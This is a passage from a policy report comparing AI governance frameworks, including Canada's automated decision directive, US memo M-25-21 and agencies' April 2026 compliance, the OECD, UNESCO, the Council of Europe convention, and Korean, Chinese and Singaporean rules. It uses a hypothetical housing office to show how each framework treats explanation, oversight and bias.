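It is also hard to tell how many assessments are missing. For its first public register of AI systems, the government combined the published assessments with other sources, including access-to-information requests and answers to questions in Parliament, so the assessments alone were evidently an incomplete record of federal AI. This doesn't prove that departments broke the rules, since many systems, such as spam filters, need no assessment. But a member of the public who can't find a system's assessment has no easy way to know whether the department needed one.

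AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls for continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight and mandatory safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough for its use. The AI safety organisation wants safeguards for advanced AI comparable to those in aviation and nuclear power. Safeguards that strict would be excessive for processing visa applications, though continuous monitoring would not be. The government has responded to its critics mainly by revising the directive, most recently in June 2025, after comments from experts inside and outside government.

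### What M-25-21 requires

On 3 April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). OMB told agencies to adopt AI faster and to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" uses. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as civil rights, access to housing or credit, government services, or health and safety. According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, this single category replaced the Biden administration's separate ones for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety. National security systems come under other rules, including those for defence.

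The memo lists 15 uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, fraud detection in public services and risk assessments of people seeking entry to the United States. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing. An American version of the visa software would probably be high-impact if it approved applications by itself. If it only sorted files for officers, the agency could argue that the officers' own review was the principal basis for each decision. The Canadian directive leaves less room for this argument because it also covers systems that only assist an officer's judgment.

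For high-impact uses, agencies must:

- test the system before deployment, with attention to results in the real world;
- complete an impact assessment, which an agency employee who did not help develop the system reviews and another official signs to accept the risk;
- monitor the system for harmful effects, including possible violations of civil rights, and for changes in its data or setting;
- train the people who operate it;
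- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate";
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

The monitoring duty in effect covers drift, and the memo is more specific about it than the 2023 Canadian text. But none of the seven practices requires an agency to give someone the reasons for a decision, or even to tell them that it used AI, which makes the chance to appeal less useful. The Administrative Procedure Act partly fills this gap by generally requiring federal agencies to state briefly why they denied a written application, though the statement need not mention the software. Vought also writes that the memo creates no rights for the public, so a person can't sue just because an agency skipped one of the practices.

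In the United States, small, temporary pilots are exempt from the required practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them and, when possible, people can opt out. In Canada, a pilot that affects decisions about real people must comply with the directive. The US agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

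### Agencies after the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place or stop using the systems that did not comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports on how they stood later that month, after its reporters contacted 28 agencies and read their public lists of AI uses:

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
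| Labor | Reported full compliance, and listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal details |
| Veterans Affairs | Reported compliance, completed the entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to development |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but listed monitoring as in progress and the independent review as incomplete |
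| State | Gave no information on appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact, and had not met every requirement for the other |
| Energy | Reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot software as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services | Had published no updated list, and did not reply |

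Agencies fill in the entries themselves, so a completed entry does not prove that an agency ran a test or set up an appeal. Safeguards may exist even where an entry is missing, but the public cannot check. This matters most at Homeland Security, whose agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them from biometric data. A person the app misidentifies may need a human review within minutes. The department had been in a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution rejected that as an excuse because officials had known the deadline was coming.

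Reclassification is harder to judge. The Department of Energy may well have been right about Copilot, since an office assistant that drafts emails is not normally the basis for decisions about people. But reclassification frees a system from all seven practices, while a waiver covers only particular practices and expires unless the agency renews it. An agency that wants to avoid the work therefore has more reason to reclassify. The one waiver FedScoop describes does little to ease this concern, because the department waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos that it had not classified as high-impact.

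Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, warned that some of the riskiest federal tools lack real oversight without the required practices. He also noted that agencies had about two years to prepare, since many of the requirements date from the Biden administration's policy of March 2024. The Environmental Protection Agency replied that it was still confirming the status of its systems and would correct any problems as part of its standard process. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements.

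Vought leaves so much to the agencies because he thinks that central approvals slow down useful technology and that the officials responsible for a programme's results should also answer for its risks. To limit the conflict of interest, the memo requires a reviewer from outside the development team and public summaries of reclassifications and waivers. But the reviewer still works for the agency and may hesitate to criticise a project its leaders want. The public summaries could partly make up for this, but only if agencies publish them.

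## How the frameworks compare

A Canadian department that uses software to refuse an application must usually give the applicant the reasons, but the US memorandum M-25-21 does not require American agencies to do so. Both governments ask for testing, monitoring and human involvement, so their rules would look much the same in a list of shared principles, which is the form most comparisons of AI ethics frameworks have taken.

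### What the surveys counted

In early 2018, Jessica Fjeld was collecting new sets of AI principles. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), she recalls noticing that the same terms kept recurring and wondering how similar the documents were.

*Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) analysed 84 documents, 88% of them published after 2016. Companies wrote 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34, and no African or South American country had a document of its own in the sample.

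No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency came closest, with 73 (87%), followed by justice and fairness with 68 (81%). But the figure of 73 doesn't show how many documents asked for explanations, because the researchers also counted disclosure and communication as transparency. A company document that promised only to publish source code would have counted the same as one that promised reasons for every refusal.

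Human oversight had no category of its own. The closest category was freedom and autonomy, which appeared in 34 documents (40%) and mostly covered things like consent and choice. The documents did mention oversight, but as a way to achieve transparency, justice or the prevention of harm.

*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) sorted 47 principles from 36 documents into eight themes. Transparency and explainability appeared in 94% of the documents, and human control of technology in 69%. Human oversight therefore looks like a major concern in this survey, while the 2019 survey might make it seem minor, but much of the difference comes from the headings they used. The 2020 survey's theme of human control also combined quite different demands, such as human review of a decision, a chance to opt out of automation, and general statements that people should stay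 in charge.

A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 200 documents and again found transparency most often, in more than four-fifths of them, but it counted transparency together with explainability and auditability. Counts also give every document the same weight. In the 2019 survey, a blog post by the game software company Unity counted as much as the European guidelines.

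Jobin, Ienca and Vayena recognised that the agreement was partly superficial, since documents that shared a principle differed over what it meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice. Most documents that called for transparency did so to reduce harm and improve AI, some for legal reasons or to build trust, and only a few to support democracy. One guideline proposed making sure that AI met public expectations instead of requiring that people could understand it.

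Monitoring was scattered even more widely, appearing under justice, prevention of harm and trust. The requirement closest to drift detection, that a system's insights remain valid over time, appeared under sustainability, alongside energy use.

The documents gave less detail on how to check compliance. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 22 guidelines and found that only four mentioned certification of AI products. More practical aids existed by 2022, when *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) listed procurement guides and an "ethics canvas" for design teams alongside the statements of principle.

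### The OECD principles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, set out its AI principles in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), last revised in May 2024. Under the current text, organisations that develop or use AI should give people enough information to challenge an output that harms them. Organisations should also explain in plain language the data, factors or logic behind an output, but only "where feasible and useful".

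That condition does not apply to the information people need to challenge a decision. A lender with an unexplainable model could therefore argue that it needn't describe the model's logic, but it would still have to give a refused applicant the information she needs to challenge the refusal. The lender might then rely on a broader condition, since everything the principle requires depends on the context and the state of the art.

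The OECD AI Principles include human oversight in two places. It is one of the safeguards for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, partly because people may misuse a system or use it for something its developers never intended. Under safety, people should also be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm, a purpose the OECD emphasised in the 2024 revision.

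The OECD's 2019 text listed bias under robustness, security and safety, as one of the risks that organisations should manage continuously. In the same 2024 revision, the OECD moved risk management, including the management of bias, to accountability as "the most appropriate principle". Non-discrimination was already a separate value under human rights. Bias is still a technical problem, but the change makes it harder to treat as only technical because someone is now accountable for managing it.

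The OECD principles are not legally binding, but adherents make a political commitment to do their best to follow them. OECD's *Evolving with innovation* reported 47 adherents, including the EU.

### UNESCO's recommendation

All 193 members of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, according to the New Zealand National Commission for UNESCO's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. The agreement was easier to reach because the recommendation is not binding. Global Partners Digital's *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* reports that many states made clear during the negotiations that the text was entirely voluntary.

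The UNESCO text ties explanation to law more closely than the OECD principles do. According to UNESCO, a system's opacity may infringe people's right to a fair trial and an effective remedy if it prevents them from effectively challenging a decision. UNESCO adds that a lack of transparency limits the areas in which such a system can legally be used.

The recommendation is also unusually specific about what should follow a decision that affects a person's rights and freedoms. The person should be able to learn the reasons for the decision, and then put their case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct it. At first, the Finnish loan applicant could neither learn the reasons nor ask staff for a review.

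UNESCO bases human oversight mainly on responsibility. It must always be possible to trace responsibility for an AI system to a person or a legal entity, and oversight includes scrutiny by the public as well as by individual reviewers. People may hand over control to AI in limited contexts, but a human should make the final decision when the effects are hard to reverse or lives may be at stake.

UNESCO addresses bias under fairness and calls for effective remedies. It also calls for monitoring at every stage of a system's life and suggests a certification scheme, with regular checks of robustness and compliance with ethical guidelines. A system could lose its certificate or have to be recertified if necessary.

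### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. It is the first binding international treaty on AI. It sets out what governments' laws and other measures must achieve, and does not directly regulate companies.

Article 14 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024) covers systems that could significantly affect human rights. Governments must ensure that affected people get enough information to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed", and sometimes the use of the system itself. This goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies only to fully automated decisions. But Article 14 requires remedies only as far as a country's other international obligations do, and while authorised public bodies must always get the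 information, affected people must get it only "where appropriate and applicable".

The frameworks share the word "oversight", but Article 8 uses it in an unexpected sense. Amoroso (2025) explains in *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?* that the word refers there to institutional supervision, such as audits, review boards and regulators. A government could satisfy Article 8 by setting up an AI inspectorate, even if nobody ever reviewed an individual decision.

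The June 2022 draft included a right to human review of decisions that AI made or substantially informed and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human instead. Negotiators had removed the right to review by July 2023 and the option of dealing with a human by December. The drafting group met in private, so the reasons are not on record, but Amoroso cites reports that the United States opposed binding language on human involvement. Negotiators wanted countries outside the Council of Europe to sign.

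Human oversight remains in the explanatory report, as an example of the safeguards that governments "should" provide under Article 15. The report is, by its own terms, not an authoritative interpretation of the convention. Amoroso therefore concludes that the convention contains no duty of human oversight, but argues that general human rights law may require it. His main reason is that people and machines make different kinds of mistakes, so a person can catch errors that a system can't recognise.

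He goes too far when he writes that a human in the loop can prevent or soften most such failures. In the pooled experiments, people working with an AI generally did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. But the rest of his argument doesn't depend on that claim, because a right to have a person look at your case can be worth having even if reviewers rarely improve the average result.

The convention was not yet in force in late October 2026. According to the Council of Europe, it needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, lists 21 signatories, but only the EU, which is not a Council of Europe member, had ratified it, on 15 May 2026.

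Governments can also choose how to deal with private companies. Norway declared it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to them, while the EU will do so through the AI Act. The Act's high-risk duties don't start until December 2027, so European companies will notice little change before then. The convention doesn't cover national defence.

### South Korea, China and Singapore

Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, people affected by AI should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind a result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI, such as systems that screen loan or job applicants, need a plan for these explanations, a risk management plan, and people who manage and supervise the system.

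The Korean Act requires explanations only as far as is technically possible, so a lender with a complicated model could at least argue that it doesn't have to explain a decision. In the EU, the Court of Justice has held that complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining an automated decision. The Korean Act deals with bias only indirectly, by asking companies to try to assess the effects on fundamental rights beforehand. Fines are capped at 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year.

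In September 2021 an expert committee under China's Ministry of Science and Technology published the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*. The norms are not binding, but their wording on human control is among the strongest of any framework. People should be free to refuse an AI service, to withdraw from it at any time and to suspend the system. Explainability is one of several technical qualities that developers should improve, along with reliability and resistance to interference, but the norms don't give anyone a right to it. Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 does, letting people demand an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects their interests. It also lets them refuse a decision made by automated means alone.

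Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework* (second edition, 2020) is voluntary and written primarily for companies. It treats explanation mainly as a way to build understanding and trust. Companies choose how much human involvement a decision needs by estimating the likelihood and severity of harm. An online shop can let its product recommendations run without a human, while a hospital would want a doctor to decide on treatment.

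Where a company can't explain a model, the framework suggests that it document whether the model consistently gives the same result for the same input. This is a sensible engineering test, but for an applicant it is a poor substitute for an explanation, since the Finnish credit score would have passed it.

### The frameworks side by side

The entries below give each framework's main emphasis. They omit the GDPR because it regulates personal data in general, but its right to an explanation applies alongside the European texts.

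| Framework | Reason for explainability | Who is owed an explanation | Oversight and its purpose | Where bias belongs | Monitoring after release | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European guidelines, 2019 | Contesting decisions, and trust | Affected people, as far as possible | In the loop, on the loop or in command, to protect autonomy | Fairness, partly data governance | Expected | Voluntary |
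| OECD principles | Understanding and challenging outputs | Affected people | A safeguard for rights, and a way to override or shut down unsafe systems | Accountability, and non-discrimination as a value | Expected, as ongoing risk management | Political commitment |
| UNESCO recommendation | Fair trial, remedy and public scrutiny | People whose rights a decision affects | Individual and public, to keep people responsible | Fairness | Expected at every stage | Voluntary |
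| Council of Europe convention | Contesting decisions | Authorised bodies, and affected people where appropriate | Institutional supervision, to protect human rights | Equality | Required, for risks to rights | Binding on parties once in force |
| EU AI Act | Correct use, and informing affected people | Deployers, and affected people who ask | People can monitor, override and stop a system, to protect health, safety and rights | Data governance, with feedback loops under robustness | Required of providers | Binding, high-risk duties from December 2027 |
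| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Protecting rights, and trust | Affected people, where technically possible | People supervise high-impact AI, to keep it safe and reliable | Rights assessment, which is encouraged | Required for high-impact AI, as risk management | Binding since January 2026 |
| China's ethical norms | Safety and control | Nobody in particular | People can refuse, leave or suspend AI, to keep it under human control | Data and algorithm development | Expected of suppliers | Voluntary |
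| Singapore's model framework | Understanding and trust | Customers and other stakeholders | Depends on the likelihood and severity of harm, to limit that harm | Data quality | Recommended | Voluntary |
| US, NATO and UK defence principles | Sound use and audit by staff | Relevant personnel | Human judgement and the ability to switch off, for responsible and lawful use | A principle of its own | Testing over the life cycle | Policy, with directives that bind US and UK staff |
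| NIST framework | Debugging, monitoring and audit | Operators, overseers and users | Each organisation defines it, to manage risk | Fairness | Recommended | Voluntary |
| GAO framework | Outside scrutiny | External stakeholders | Supervision procedures, to ensure accountability | Data and performance | Expected, with limits for drift | Guidance for agencies and auditors |
| FDA change plans | No duty to explain outputs | Nobody | The agency approves planned changes, for safety | Risk assessment of the changes | Incident reports, and more for some devices | Optional plans under binding law |
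| Canadian directive | Procedural fairness | People refused, from Level II | A human decides at Levels III and IV, where the impact is high | Quality assurance | Required | Binding on departments |
| M-25-21 | No duty to explain decisions | Nobody | Suitable to the use, to limit harm | Civil rights checks within monitoring | Required for high-impact uses | Binding on agencies, no rights for the public |

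### Explaining to the family or to the caseworker

As a hypothetical example of what these choices change, a city's housing office uses a model to rank families waiting for a flat. One family gets a low rank because the records list three usable rooms in its current home, although damp has ruined one of them.

If the explanation is for the operator, as in the defence principles and most of Article 13 of the AI Act, the work falls to the supplier's designers and whoever trains the caseworkers. A reasonable test is whether a caseworker can interpret the screen, for instance by knowing that the rank is relative to other families and that the model is unreliable for very large households. She might pass this test and still rank the family too low, because the screen has no information about damp.

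If the explanation is for the family, legal or customer service staff will probably have to work with the developers to write letters that ordinary people can use. The office could test the letters by planting a mistake in some sample files and checking whether readers find it. "We counted three usable rooms" would pass this test, but "Your rank reflects an overall assessment of housing need" would fail, even if readers liked its tone.

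Auditors need different information. Under the Council of Europe's convention, governments must give authorised bodies information that would help an auditor find out whether the model undercounts damp rooms across the whole city. No single family could discover this from its own letter.

The purpose of an explanation also determines which excuses for not giving one are acceptable. Good technical records may be enough for debugging, but not for letting the family contest its rank.

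### What oversight is for

The frameworks justify oversight by autonomy, safety, lawful use or accountability, and often by several at once. The housing office would have to do different things for each:

| Purpose | Who does most of the work | What would count as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Service designers | A family can have a person assess its case instead |
| Safety | Engineers | Staff can halt the ranking without any family losing its place |
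| Lawful use | Lawyers and trained caseworkers | Reviewers find the unlawful rankings in a test sample |
| Accountability | Managers and auditors | An auditor can trace every ranking to a responsible person |

Accountability is the easiest test to pass. The office can put a manager's name on every ranking, and the auditor will be satisfied even if the manager has never corrected one. Naming a manager has some value, since a manager who has to answer for mistakes has a motive to pay for better checks. But the name only shows who would take the blame. The office would need a test like the one for lawful use to learn whether anyone catches errors.

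An office can also easily meet the autonomy requirement in form only. China's norms let people leave an AI service, but a family has little real choice if opting out means waiting an extra year for a caseworker. To respect autonomy in practice, the office would need enough caseworkers to keep waiting times similar with and without AI.

An office could meet the OECD's requirement for a way to override or shut down an unsafe system and still fall well short of UNESCO's requirement for a member of staff who can correct a single decision. A stop button is very useful if a software update scrambles the whole list overnight, but it doesn't help the family with the damp room, because in their case the system is working normally.

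### Where bias belongs

Suppose 1,000 of the families on the list urgently need a new home, 800 of them from the majority and 200 from a minority. Every year the model gives a high rank to 640 of the 800 (80%) but only 120 of the 200 (60%). The minority makes up a fifth of the urgent cases in the training data, as it does in reality.

A data team that checked whether the training data was representative would pass the model. A robustness team that checked for changes over time would also pass it, because the model finds 760 of the 1,000 urgent cases every year. Only comparing the two groups would reveal the gap, and a framework that classifies bias under fairness makes that comparison the obvious check.

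The heading doesn't stop anyone from running the other tests. The AI Act and the Canadian directive both require checks for bias, although neither puts them under fairness. The heading matters most when a framework is vague or a team is short of time, because people then do what their job title suggests. A data engineer will probably respond to a complaint about bias by collecting more records. If the model misses minority families because officials have long rated their homes too generously, more records of the same kind will repeat the error.

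Putting bias under fairness also has a drawback, because a fairness board may lack the engineers or the authority to close the gap. The housing office, like a hospital, would do best to have the team that checks accuracy measure the bias and a board judge it. The board could also decide whether the families the model missed should move up the list.

### Strong words and weak force

The practical value of a framework's other provisions depends on whether it is legally binding. UNESCO's recommendation calls for people to be given reasons for a decision and access to a staff member who can correct it, but someone who gets neither can't sue on the basis of the recommendation. The Council of Europe's negotiators, who were writing binding law, dropped the right to human review before they finished.

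Governments tend to make more generous promises when nobody can enforce them, but the GDPR and Canada's directive are binding exceptions. The GDPR gives people a right to human intervention in many automated decisions, and Canada's directive requires departments to give reasons for most refusals. Both build on older legal traditions, of data protection and of fair procedure, in which officials and companies already had to justify themselves. The convention's drafters could draw on a similar tradition in human rights law, but they also wanted signatures from countries with very different rules on automated decisions.

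Binding rules also differ greatly in their penalties. The maximum fine for breaching most of the AI Act's high-risk duties is at least several hundred times the maximum under Korea's law. The Korean fine may cost a large lender less than one good audit. Until that fine rises, the lender's main reasons to comply are to protect its reputation, keep its customers and avoid the risk that a regulator orders it to change the system.
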